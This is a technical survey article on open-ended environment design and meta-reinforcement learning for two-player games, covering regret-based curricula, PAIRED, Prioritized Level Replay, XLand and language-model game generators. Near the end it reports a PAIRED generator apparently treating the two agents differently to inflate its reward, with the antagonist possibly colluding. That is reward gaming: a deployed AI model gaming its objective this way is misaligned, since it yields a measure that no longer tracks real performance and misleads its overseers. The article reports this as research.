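# Open-ended environment design and meta-reinforcement learning for agents in competitive two-player games

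## The training problem and its basic concepts

Open-ended environment design is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an algorithm, instead of a person, creates the situations an agent trains in and changes them as the agent improves. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward that it learns to increase. In a competitive two-player game, the training situation includes the other player, so the algorithm has to supply opponents as well as environments. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a complementary approach that trains the agent to adapt to an unfamiliar game while playing it.

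### Two agents in a walled grid

In LaserTag, two agents move around a square grid with walls and try to tag each other with a beam of light. In *MAESTRO*, Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) built a version in which each agent sees only the 5×5 patch in front of it and can turn left, turn right, step forward, shoot or do nothing. A tag ends the round, giving the shooter a reward of 1 and the other agent a reward of −1. If time runs out with nobody tagged, both agents get 0.

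Suppose an agent trains on one map, an open room, against one opponent that always charges. It will probably learn to turn towards the opponent and shoot first. That habit is useless in a maze, where the opponent is behind a wall and the agent has never had to find its way round a corner. Even in the open room, which it has seen thousands of times, the agent may lose to an opponent that keeps to the edge and shoots from the side. If the rule changes so that the point goes to whoever first reaches a marked square, the agent will keep chasing its opponent even though tagging it no longer earns a point.

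A task consists of the map, the rules and goals, and the opponent's way of playing. This agent has only ever had one task, and more practice on it would not help. Jiang (2023) writes in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that learning ends once the agent has mastered the environments it trains in. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls this a "learning wall" and attributes it to the finite stock of challenges in a fixed training set.

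### Policies, returns and equilibria

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps what the agent observes, and often what it remembers, to an action or to probabilities over actions; "if the opponent is straight ahead, shoot" is a scrap of one. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

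With γ = 0.99, a tag after 20 steps is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so tagging sooner gives a higher return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

LaserTag is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. How well a policy does therefore depends on the opponent. The best response to a given opponent is the policy that does best against it. If the opponent always hides in the north-east corner, the best response approaches that corner while staying out of the line of fire, but it may do very badly against other opponents.

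A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when each plays every move a third of the time. Jiang notes that two-player zero-sum games always have at least one equilibrium and that multiple equilibria are interchangeable, which makes equilibrium play a natural target for training. But equilibrium play is cautious, since a player who mixes the moves equally only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. A player who noticed the pattern would win every time.

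### Where the opponents come from

The simplest source of opponents is self-play, in which the agent trains against copies of itself. The opponent is then always about as strong as the agent. An agent that learns to charge soon meets copies that charge, learns to sidestep them, and then has to deal with copies that sidestep. This process can cycle, since an agent may forget how to beat an older version of itself while learning to beat the latest one. Many systems therefore draw opponents from an opponent pool, a store of policies that are usually frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training.

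A population is a set of agents that are all still learning. The literature does not keep this term distinct from "opponent pool". Samvelyan and colleagues write of a "population" of co-players (a co-player is any other player in the game, opponent or partner), but its members are past policies with frozen weights and only one agent learns, so it is an opponent pool. A frozen opponent's policy does not change, so a record of which levels the agent finds hard against it will not become outdated because of the opponent. In a population, every opponent keeps changing, and training requires computation for many learners instead of one.

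### Levels, generators and curricula

The map has its own vocabulary, most of which comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from an environment in which the designer states what may vary, such as the positions of the walls, but leaves the values open. These open values are the free parameters. Setting all of them gives a level, which is one concrete maze or race track. Θ is the set of possible settings, and θ is one setting, hence one level. With a single agent, such an environment is formally called an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process. It is "underspecified" because the parameters are left open and "partially observable" because the agent sees only part of the environment. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the decision process with a stochastic game, its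 counterpart for several players. *COvolve* (2026), a system in which large language models generate both the environments and the policies, still defines a level in the same way.

A generator is the procedure that proposes levels. The LaserTag generator picks a grid size between 5×5 and 15×15 and a wall density between 0 and 50 per cent, both uniformly at random. It then scatters the walls and places the two agents in random positions, facing random directions.

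Domain randomisation trains an agent on whatever environments the generator produces, regardless of how the agent is doing. It takes little compute and, in Jiang's judgement, is often a strong baseline. But random generation rarely produces structure. Dennis and colleagues point out that randomly placed blocks are unlikely to form proper walls, so an agent trained on them gets little practice at mazes. Domain randomisation also keeps giving the agent empty rooms long after it has mastered them.

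A curriculum is a distribution of training tasks that changes as the learner, or student, improves. Dennis and colleagues named the automatic construction of such distributions unsupervised environment design (UED). The developer supplies only the environment with its free parameters, and the method chooses which levels the current student should train on. Their formal definition also includes domain randomisation as the limiting case that ignores the student, but the methods of interest are those that respond to the student.

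### Regret on two levels

A method that chooses levels in response to the student needs a way to measure how useful each level is for training. The level on which the student scores worst can be a very bad choice, even though it looks reasonable. In an example that ignores discounting, a student plays the same opponent on two LaserTag levels.

On level A, a wall completely separates the two agents. Neither can tag the other, so every policy, including the student's, has a return of 0. The LaserTag generator does sometimes produce such levels. On level B, which has winding corridors, the student wins 60 per cent of its rounds and loses 40 per cent, for an average return of 0.2. The best possible policy against this opponent would win 90 per cent and lose 10 per cent, for an average return of 0.8.

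| Level | Student's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: agents sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: winding corridors | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Regret is the last column: the return that the best possible policy would get on a task, minus the return that the student gets. If V is the average return, π the student's policy, π* the best policy for the task and π′ the opponent's policy, then

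regret(θ, π′) = V(π*; θ, π′) − V(π; θ, π′).

Selecting levels by lowest return picks level A every time, and the student learns nothing, whereas selecting by highest regret picks level B, where the student can still learn. Dennis and colleagues made this argument against the older practice of rewarding a level-building adversary whenever the agent scores badly. An adversary rewarded this way does best by building mazes with unreachable goals.

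The formula includes the opponent because regret depends on the opponent as well as the level. Against a weaker opponent, one that the student already beats as often as any policy could, the regret on level B would be zero even though the level is the same. Nobody knows the best possible return on a newly generated level, so every working system relies on an estimate. PAIRED, the method Dennis and colleagues proposed, uses the score of a second learning agent as that estimate.

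### Adapting during play

Even with a good curriculum, an agent can still learn a policy that plays the same way against every new opponent. Meta-RL trains the agent on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one from a little experience. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the agent to the current task. The outer loop samples tasks, runs the inner loop on each, and adjusts the inner loop so that it produces better policies.

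In one widely used form of meta-reinforcement learning, the agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from each moment to the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning sets the network's weights in the outer loop. The inner loop happens through changes in the network's internal activity, and *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that it can continue even with the weights frozen. For example, a LaserTag agent of this kind might lose its first round to an opponent that ambushes it from the left, then check the left side in the second.

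Researchers test such an agent on held-out tasks, meaning tasks they kept out of training. Zero-shot performance is how well the agent does on its first attempt. Few-shot performance is how well it does after a few attempts without retraining, and the difference between the two measures how much the agent has adapted.

### What "open-ended" means

Training is open-ended if the agent keeps facing new challenges as it improves. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) gives the closest formal definition, in which an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any moment, it will later produce something the observer counts as new. Because novelty alone is easy to produce, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) also requires the output to be learnable, meaning that a longer history makes it easier to predict. A television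 that switches between unrelated channels fails this test because it keeps surprising the viewer, but what it showed before doesn't help predict what comes next.

Other definitions of "open-ended" are less strict. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) applies the term to reinforcement learning in which the designers know the set of possible tasks but have no known target distribution over them, so even a finite collection of mazes can qualify. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) finds that the field still lacks a rigorous definition and proposes one based on whether ever better performance requires the agent to keep acquiring information at a rate that does not fall to zero.

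LaserTag is not open-ended on the stricter reading. A 15×15 grid has 225 cells, which allow more than 10⁶⁰ arrangements of walls, and an agent will only ever see a tiny fraction of them. But every arrangement is a walled grid with two taggers, and at some point new arrangements stop requiring new skills. Jiang wrote in 2023 that no artificial system had yet sustained an open-ended process. In much of this literature, "open-ended" is best read as describing an aim.

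### Origins

One of the two lines of work that led here came from competitive games. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained 30 agents together at Capture the Flag, a team game within the shooter Quake III Arena. Every match took place on a newly generated map, with teammates and opponents of similar skill drawn from the 30. All 30 kept learning, which makes them a population in the proper sense. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) set two teams to play hide-and-seek among randomly generated rooms, with boxes and ramps that the players could move and lock. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, the seekers learned to climb over the barricades using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away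 beforehand. Each trick gave the other team a new problem to solve, and a curriculum that competition creates in this way is called an autocurriculum. In both projects the maps were random and did not depend on how the players were doing.

In the other line of work, which came from evolutionary computation, the environment changed in response to the agents. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argued that competition on a fixed task has a ceiling, because two agents pushing each other off a pedestal face the same task however long they practise. POET itself has no opponents. It keeps a list of obstacle courses, each paired with a simulated two-legged walker, and begins with flat ground. It mutates existing courses to make new ones with wider gaps or taller stumps, trains each walker on its own course, and tests walkers on one another's courses in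 case a skill transfers. A mutated course can join the list only if the walker that comes with it scores between 50 and 300, on a scale where finishing with 230 counts as a solution. This screens out courses that are too hard or too easy. Dennis and colleagues (2020) objected that such thresholds must be chosen by hand, proposed regret as the measure of difficulty, and named the problem unsupervised environment design. XLand (Open Ended Learning Team, 2021) varied the goals of the game as well as the maps, and MAESTRO brought regret-based selection to two-player games by choosing level and opponent as a pair.

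### The training loop

Dennis and colleagues describe the basic cycle. Training starts from a random policy, generates environments that suit it, trains the policy in them, and repeats until the policy stops changing or the resources run out. A test on unfamiliar tasks follows. With opponents included, the parts connect like this:

generator → selection rule → opponent pool → student → back to the selection rule, with the test outside the loop

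1. The generator proposes a level, say a 9×9 grid with 30 per cent wall.
2. The selection rule decides whether the student will train on it. Under domain randomisation it accepts everything. A regret-based rule stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and returns to them.
3. The opponent pool supplies the other player. In pure self-play it contains nothing except the student's current self. Some systems choose the opponent before the level, or both at once.
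4. The student plays, and reinforcement learning updates its policy. A meta-RL student may play several rounds of the same task and keep its memory between them. The outcome goes back to the selection rule as a fresh score for that level and opponent, and from time to time the system freezes a copy of the student and adds it to the pool.
5. The test puts the student on held-out levels against opponents it has never met. For LaserTag these are maps drawn by people, and the opponents are agents from other training runs and methods, an arrangement known as cross-play. No result from the test flows back into the loop. If it did, the held-out tasks would become training tasks, and the student's score on them would no longer show how it copes with something new.

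## How the space of competitive tasks is built

The student practises only on levels that the generator produces. A selection rule can pick out rare levels and return to them, but it cannot choose a level that the generator never proposes. The generator's design therefore determines, before training starts, which tasks are possible and how often each turns up by chance. Existing generators range from programs that sample a handful of random numbers to language models that write complete games. The richer ones need far more checking, because a newly written rulebook may not describe a playable game, whereas any whole number from 5 to 15 is a valid grid size.

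### Levels as numbers

The LaserTag generator varies only the grid, its walls and the agents' starting positions, so an agent trained only on its levels never plays a game in which reaching a marked square earns a point.

Random generation narrows the range further. A straight corridor of ten open cells with walls along both sides, which a person could draw in seconds, fixes the contents of 30 cells. Even at the generator's maximum density of 50 per cent, the probability that a given stretch of grid forms this corridor is roughly 1 in 2³⁰, or one in a billion.

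In MultiCarRacing, the other game in which Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO, two cars race one lap of a track. The generator picks 12 random control points within a fixed distance of the centre of the field and uses them to define a closed Bézier curve, a smooth loop that bends towards the points without having to pass through them. This loop becomes the road. A level is thus 24 numbers, two coordinates for each point, and a small shift in one point bends the track only slightly. Both cars share the same road, so unlike in LaserTag, no level can seal the agents off from each other.

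The track consists of n tiles. The first car to reach a tile earns 1000/n points and the second earns 500/n, or 4 and 2 points on a 250-tile track. Each car also loses 0.1 points per time step. The game is not strictly zero-sum, because a car that leaves the track forfeits points that its opponent does not gain. Samvelyan and colleagues count the car with the higher return as the winner. As in LaserTag, environments differ only in their geometry.

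### XLand: goals as logical formulas

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, made the goals of the game variable too. Their environment, XLand, is a simulated 3D space in which up to three players walk around, carry objects and see through a first-person camera. A task has three parts:

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)).

Here w is the world, gᵢ is player i's goal, and π₂ to πₙ are the co-players' policies. The student is player 1.

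The world is the complete starting state, made up of the floor plan, which the generator assembles from tiles and ramps on several levels, and the positions of the players and objects. Objects come in three colours (black, purple, yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid, slab). Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place. Stooke and colleagues estimate that floors of 9×9 tiles alone allow more than 10¹⁶ different layouts, even excluding those with badly connected ramps or too little accessible space.

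Goals use a small vocabulary of predicates, statements about the current state that are either true (1) or false (0). A predicate states that one thing is near, on, holding or seeing another, or that it is not. A goal joins predicates with "and" into options, and joins the options with "or". An example is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it". If φᵢⱼ is predicate j of option i, the reward in state s is

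r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s).

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is true. The player earns 1 point for each time step in which its goal holds and 0 otherwise. Play lasts 900 steps, which is two minutes. Each player sees its own goal but not the others'.

Two-player hide-and-seek needs one predicate per player:

- g_seek = see(me, opponent)
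- g_hide = not(see(opponent, me))

"Me" is whichever player has the goal, so both formulas depend on whether the seeker sees the hider. If it does for 300 of the 900 steps, the seeker collects 300 points and the hider 600, ignoring discounting. The two scores always add up to 900, so the game is purely competitive.

### Measuring competitiveness and balance

When goals are drawn at random, two players can turn out to be rivals, partners or indifferent to each other. Stooke and colleagues measure how competitive a pair of goals is using only the goals' formulas. They list every combination of true and false values that the predicates can take. Competitiveness is the number of combinations that reward some players but not all, divided by the number that reward at least one. In hide-and-seek, every combination rewards exactly one player, so competitiveness is 1. If both players have the same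 goal, such as bringing a yellow pyramid near a yellow sphere, it is 0. Cooperativeness is 1 minus competitiveness.

Balance helps detect games in which one player has the easier job. It is the highest cooperativeness the game can reach when colours in the goals are swapped. The reasoning is that holding a purple sphere should be about as hard as holding a yellow one, so goals that differ only in colour are equally difficult. In Capture the Cube, one player wants the black cube on the blue floor and off the red floor, and the other wants the reverse. Swapping the floor colours in one goal makes the two goals identical, so balance is 1 even though the game is fully competitive.

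For hide-and-seek, Stooke and colleagues give a balance of 1/3. That value follows if the swap can also exchange the two players, who have colours of their own. The hider's goal then becomes "the hider does not see the seeker", which leaves four combinations:

| Seeker sees hider | Hider sees seeker | Seeker's reward | Hider's reward after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 |
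| no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | 0 | 1 |

Three combinations reward at least one player, and one of those rewards both, so the value is 1/3. It measures how alike the two goals are, not how often either side wins, and it does not depend on the world. In hide-and-seek, an empty hall favours the seeker and a maze favours the hider, but the formulas and the balance are the same in both. The count also gives every combination equal weight, however rarely it comes up in play.

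Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 predicates, combined into goals of three options with three predicates each, give at least 10³⁷ different two-player games. They count reward functions instead of formulas because many formulas define the same reward function. For example, "see a purple sphere or do not see a purple sphere" and "hold a yellow cube or do not hold a yellow cube" are both always true. Goals like these are trivial because every policy is optimal for them.

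The space of XLand goals is large, but each goal depends only on the current state, so no formula can express "touch the purple sphere first and the yellow one afterwards" or "win two rounds out of three".

### Rules that change what objects do

In the original XLand, a sphere behaves like a sphere in every task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, introduced XLand 2.0, in which a task can also contain production rules. A production rule has a condition and a list of objects to create, which may be empty. When the condition becomes true, the objects it names vanish and the listed objects appear. For example:

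near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube

A player whose goal is to hold a purple cube may start in a world without one and have to make it. If another rule makes the yellow sphere needed to make it vanish on touching a pyramid, a careless move can make the goal impossible for the rest of that attempt. Although goals refer only to the present state, the rules let them depend indirectly on earlier events, since some objects exist only if a particular combination has already happened.

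The environment can hide the rules in three ways. It can conceal a whole rule, so that the player knows only that one exists. It can mask one object wherever it appears in the rules. Or it can name the objects in a condition without revealing which relation between them triggers the rule. A player facing hidden rules has to experiment, which makes these tasks suitable for training agents such as AdA that adapt during play. The team estimates that there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

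### GameSmith: games written as code

A person still had to write XLand's predicates and the form of its rules. A language model can write the rules of a new game directly as a program, but the program may run without errors and still implement the wrong game. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits what the model may write and then checks the result. The students are also language models, and they play text games by reading the position and writing a move.

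1. **Fixed templates.** GameSmith has three templates, based on the three hand-written games of SPIRAL, an earlier self-play system: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a tiny poker game) and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. Each template contains code that no generated game can alter. That code deals cards, decides what each player sees, reads moves and hands out rewards that add up to zero.

2. **Generated rules.** OpenAI's GPT-5 first acts as designer and describes a new game in plain language. It then acts as engineer and fills in a few functions that the template leaves open. For a board game these settle which moves are legal, what a move does and who has won. For a card game the main one ranks the hands. If a test fails, the engineer sees the output and may revise its code, up to five attempts in all.

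3. **Replay from shared seeds.** A random seed fixes the shuffles and other chance events in a game. GameSmith runs two copies of a game from the same seed with the same moves and checks how the results relate. To test for leaks, it changes the opponent's hidden cards in one copy, and everything the first player sees must stay the same until the cards are revealed. To test a rule change, it checks that the change makes a difference. Other tests look for games that never end and games that sensible players cannot play.

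4. **A second implementation.** Qwen3-32B, a model from a different family, writes its own version from the same description without seeing the engineer's code. GameSmith plays both versions from 60 shared seeds and rejects the game if they disagree on a single result.

5. **Rejection of duplicates.** The system records how each game behaves under random play, including its length and how often someone wins. If two games look similar, it replays them against each other and rejects the newer one if all 60 results match.

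6. **Expansion into variants.** Each accepted game becomes a family. Encoding variants change only the text, for instance the symbols on the board. Rule variants change a rule, such as forbidding the centre square on the first move. Size variants change the board or the deck.

The designer proposed 80 games. Of these, 76 reached a working implementation, 75 passed the replay tests and 26 entered the collection. Together with the three original games, they make 29 families with 336 variants (173 encoding, 86 rule and 77 size). The rejection log lists one disagreement between implementations, three duplicates and one lopsided game, which does not explain the drop from 75 to 26.

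Most tests rejected nothing, so Li and colleagues checked them on 30 deliberately faulty versions of the three original games. The tests caught all 30. Only comparison with the second implementation revealed faults that gave the point to the loser, because such games still end, have rewards that add up to zero and agree with their own variants. Two models can also misread a description in the same way, so Li and colleagues checked ten accepted games by hand. Eight matched their descriptions exactly, one added a way for the game to end, and one rounded scores in a way that changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

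### Training on the generated games

Li and colleagues trained four language models in two stages. In the first, distillation, Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and each model learned to imitate Qwen3-32B's written reasoning and moves. In the second, each model improved through reinforcement learning in self-play.

A large collection causes a problem in the second stage. The training algorithm gives credit for doing better than expected, so it needs an expected return, or baseline, for each game and each seat (moving first or second). SPIRAL keeps a running average for every variant and seat, but with hundreds of variants most averages rest on a few old results. Li and colleagues replaced it with a method called CRAB, which computes the baseline as

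b = (Kȳ + κm) / (K + κ).

K is the number of other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch, and ȳ is their average return. m is the return predicted from the game's rules, size and seat, based on a fit to earlier results across the whole collection, and κ sets how much weight the prediction gets. With five plays per game, K = 4, so setting κ = 4 weights the average and the prediction equally. If the other four plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, so a win counts as 0.7 better than expected and a loss as 1.3 worse. CRAB then adjusts further for how good the current position is.

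The main results are average percentage scores on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The three middle columns show distillation from different sources with the same amount of text.

| Model | Before training | Non-game problems | Three hand-written games | GameSmith games | GameSmith plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
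| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Training on GameSmith's games gave better results than training on the three hand-written games for every model, by 1.9 to 5.2 points. It also gave better results than training on the non-game problems for three models, but clearly worse results for Mistral-Nemo. Most of the improvement on Qwen3-4B does not depend on the new games, since the three hand-written ones already raise it from 45.5 to 60.6. There is better evidence for variety from another experiment, where the average rose from 59.1 to 63.5 when the number of game families was raised from 4 to 23 and the number of recorded games was held fixed.

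These 13 benchmarks measure whether practice at games improves reasoning elsewhere. None involves an opponent, so a model could gain on all of them without becoming hard to beat. Li and colleagues tested playing strength separately on 54 variants kept out of training, against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which neither training system had used as an opponent. The model trained on GameSmith's games won 42.5 per cent of best-of-three series, and the one trained on the three hand-written games won 33.5 per cent. When the two trained models played each other, the GameSmith model won 62.7 per cent.

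Play against an unseen opponent is a modest part of the evidence. There was only one outside opponent, and the GameSmith model still lost to it more often than it won. The variants were new, but the GameSmith model had practised other versions of the same games, while its rival knew only three families of games. The rival also lost a quarter of its board games by making illegal moves or reaching its text limit. The lead was already 39.7 to 26.7 per cent after distillation, and self-play narrowed it.

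### GG-Bench: more freedom, fewer survivors

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the language model much more freedom. They asked OpenAI's o1 for 1,000 two-player games and had it program each from scratch, including the rewards. They were building GG-Bench, a test for language models, so they also trained a reinforcement learning agent on each game to serve as the opponent.

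Only 126 games passed all the filters. The earlier filters removed programs that crashed, games with too many possible moves to manage, and games that ran past 100 moves, often because the code failed to recognise a win. Finally, to test whether skill matters, Verma and colleagues saved four versions of the agent during training and kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80 per cent of the time.

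GameSmith kept 26 of 80, a higher share, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the systems used different models and tests. The templates rule out many faults in advance, but they also limit the range of games. All nine of GameSmith's new card games share the same dealing and betting code and differ in which hand wins. GG-Bench, by contrast, includes number puzzles, duels with spells and games on a line of squares.

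Filtering changes that mixture. Number games rose from 20.3 per cent of the original 1,000 games to 36.7 per cent of those that passed, while combat games fell from 31.1 to 9.4 per cent, probably because their winning conditions are harder to program. A student trained on the filtered set would get the games that are easy to code, even if the designer had asked for a different mixture. The results also depend on the model that writes the games. When Verma and colleagues repeated the process with the weaker GPT-4o, ten games passed and eight of them were near-copies of Tic-Tac-Toe.

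### What can go wrong in the space itself

**Unplayable games.** A sealed LaserTag level wastes a little computation and is easy to recognise, but whether some other games are playable depends on the players. One GameSmith trading game passed the early tests because random players traded freely. Players who tried to win never traded, since every available swap made at least one of them worse off, and every game ended in a draw. Li and colleagues therefore added a test with score-maximising players. Conversely, in one board game variant, random players almost never complete the pattern that decides the game, but better players may, and Li and colleagues kept it in training.

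If one player wins whatever either side does, regret is zero for both and there is nothing to learn. GameSmith excludes a game when the first player wins less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time under random play, and it removed one game at 5.4 per cent. However, random play is a crude guide to play between skilled players. A game can also pass this test but offer less to learn later. During self-play on the three hand-written games, draws rose from about 10 per cent to between 25 and 31 per cent as the models improved. On GameSmith's games with CRAB, draws ended between 5 and 14 per cent.

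**Faulty rewards** are harder to notice because training on them can look healthy. If a game's code rewards the loser instead of the winner, a student will steadily raise its return by learning to lose. An agent that never reads the rules is simply learning a different game, but a language model that reads them learns that the written rules are wrong. GG-Bench had no second implementation to catch such errors. Verma and colleagues inspected ten of the 126 games by hand and found all ten correct, apart from some hard-coded details. This is reassuring, but ten games are too few to rule out rare faults in the other 116.

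**Superficial variety.** More than half of GameSmith's 336 variants are the same games in different notation. These add no new strategy, but they are useful because a language model has to learn that a board with new symbols is still the same board. For rule changes, Li and colleagues measured how often the change altered the result when the moves stayed the same. The rate ranged from 2 to 100 per cent, with a median of 63. They also computed a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. The 29 families score 9.1 when compared by their rules and 5.1 when compared by how the games play out (length, number of choices and advantage to the first player). The three hand-written ones score 2.5 and 2.2.

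## How a generator scores and selects tasks

A generator can propose far more levels than a student has time to play, and most of them offer the student little to learn. Unsupervised environment design therefore needs a score for each level and a rule for using the scores to decide what the student trains on. Researchers developed these scores and rules for a single student with no opponent, mostly in mazes where the student searches for a goal square.

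### Why the hardest level is a poor choice

The level with the lowest return may be one that nobody can solve, like the sealed-off LaserTag map. Dennis and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to lower the reward of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by twisting its joints at every time step. For the first 300 rounds they capped the adversary's strength, raising the cap from 10 to 100 per cent of the hopper's. After that, the adversary made hopping impossible, and the hopper's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. An adversary rewarded for regret kept the task solvable without any cap.

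Selecting levels by regret excludes both impossible levels and levels the student has mastered, because the student already scores as well as any policy could on them.

Each way of choosing levels corresponds to an older rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Domain randomisation treats all levels as equally likely, which is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Choosing levels where the agent's return is lowest corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, and choosing levels where its regret is highest corresponds to Savage's minimax regret rule.

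### The minimax-regret guarantee

If the generator always picks the level with the highest regret, the student's best reply is a policy whose highest regret is as small as possible:

π_MMR ∈ arg min_π max_θ [V(π*; θ) − V(π; θ)].

For each policy π, the inner part finds the level θ where π falls furthest short of π*, the best policy for that level. The outer part chooses the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest.

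Dennis and colleagues proved that such a policy succeeds on every solvable level, under three conditions. Every return must count clearly as a success or a failure. The gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of returns within either group. At least one policy must be able to succeed on every solvable level.

For example, suppose that reaching the goal earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on speed, and failing earns 0. A policy that fails on one solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.8 there. A policy that solves every solvable maze never has a regret above 0.2, since it can lose points only for slowness. Minimising the highest regret therefore selects a policy that solves them all.

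The guarantee applies only if training reaches a Nash equilibrium between student and generator. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that it probably does not. The original proof assumes that the student chooses from a finite list of fixed policies. In practice, two neural networks adjust their weights against each other, and no known result ensures that this process converges.

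The NCC method replaces the generator network with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a stored set, and adds a bonus for spreading the probability over many levels. Training then provably approaches a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain noticeably from a small change, provided the set is fixed and the student learns much more slowly than the probabilities change. The proof covers regret but not some other scores, such as learnability. On a grid-world version of XLand, NCC clearly beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. In ordinary mazes, where regret can be computed exactly, NCC with regret did best by a wide margin on the hardest solvable levels.

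### PAIRED: regret as the gap between two agents

In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the student is the protagonist and the antagonist is the second agent, whose score stands in for the best possible return.

1. The generator, itself a network trained by reinforcement learning, builds a maze one object at a time. It places the agent, then the goal, then the walls.
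2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. If the antagonist scores 0, 0.7 and 0.9 and the protagonist scores 0, 0 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the generator and the antagonist to increase this number and the protagonist to reduce it.

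An impossible maze gives both agents a score of 0, so the generator gets no reward. If quick solutions score higher than slow ones, the antagonist also scores higher on simple mazes than on elaborate ones. The generator then does best by building the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the gap between their scores closes and the generator has to build a harder one. This produces a curriculum without anyone setting a difficulty threshold.

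Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED's protagonist on mazes that people had designed. It solved Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and Maze in 18 per cent. Students trained against a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10 and 0 per cent of trials, and students trained with domain randomisation solved neither. The methods performed much more similarly on simple test levels, so PAIRED's advantage lay in mazes with long routes, which random walls rarely create.

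The estimate's accuracy depends on the antagonist. If a solvable maze defeats both agents, the gap is zero and the generator gets no reward for proposing it. The gap can also overstate a task's value when the antagonist happens to be good at something unimportant. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that merely suited the antagonist.

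A more extreme case comes from robot control. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, reports that Dennis and colleagues also tried PAIRED with a generator that changed the resistance of a robot's joints while the robot was moving, but training failed. The generator appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap that both the generator and the antagonist received as reward, but the gap no longer measured regret because the two agents faced different tasks.

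The researchers never established how the generator told the agents apart. The two robots may have begun to move differently, so that the generator could identify each one from its current position. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that identified it to the generator. A maze generator cannot distinguish the agents this way because it finishes the maze before either agent moves. However, acting during play does not always lead to the problem. PAIRED's adversary also acted during play in the hopper experiment, and the resulting hopper coped better with unfamiliar masses and friction than one trained against a return-minimising adversary.

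### Prioritized Level Replay: keeping the useful random levels

A generator network learns slowly, and by the time it has adjusted to the student's weaknesses, the student may have changed. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in 2021, does without a trained generator. It draws levels at random, stores the most useful ones and returns to them:

1. Before each round, a weighted coin toss decides between a new level and a stored one.
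2. If the toss calls for a new level, the random generator supplies it. The student plays it, and the system gives it a score.
3. If the toss calls for a stored level, the system picks one, favouring high scores. The student plays it and trains on the result, and the system updates its score.
4. The store has a fixed size. A new level enters by displacing one with a lower score.

In the original version, the student also trains on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues showed that this weakens the guarantee. Let p be the share of training that comes from levels chosen for maximum regret, and let all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the student's highest regret may exceed the smallest achievable value by as much as

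2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p).

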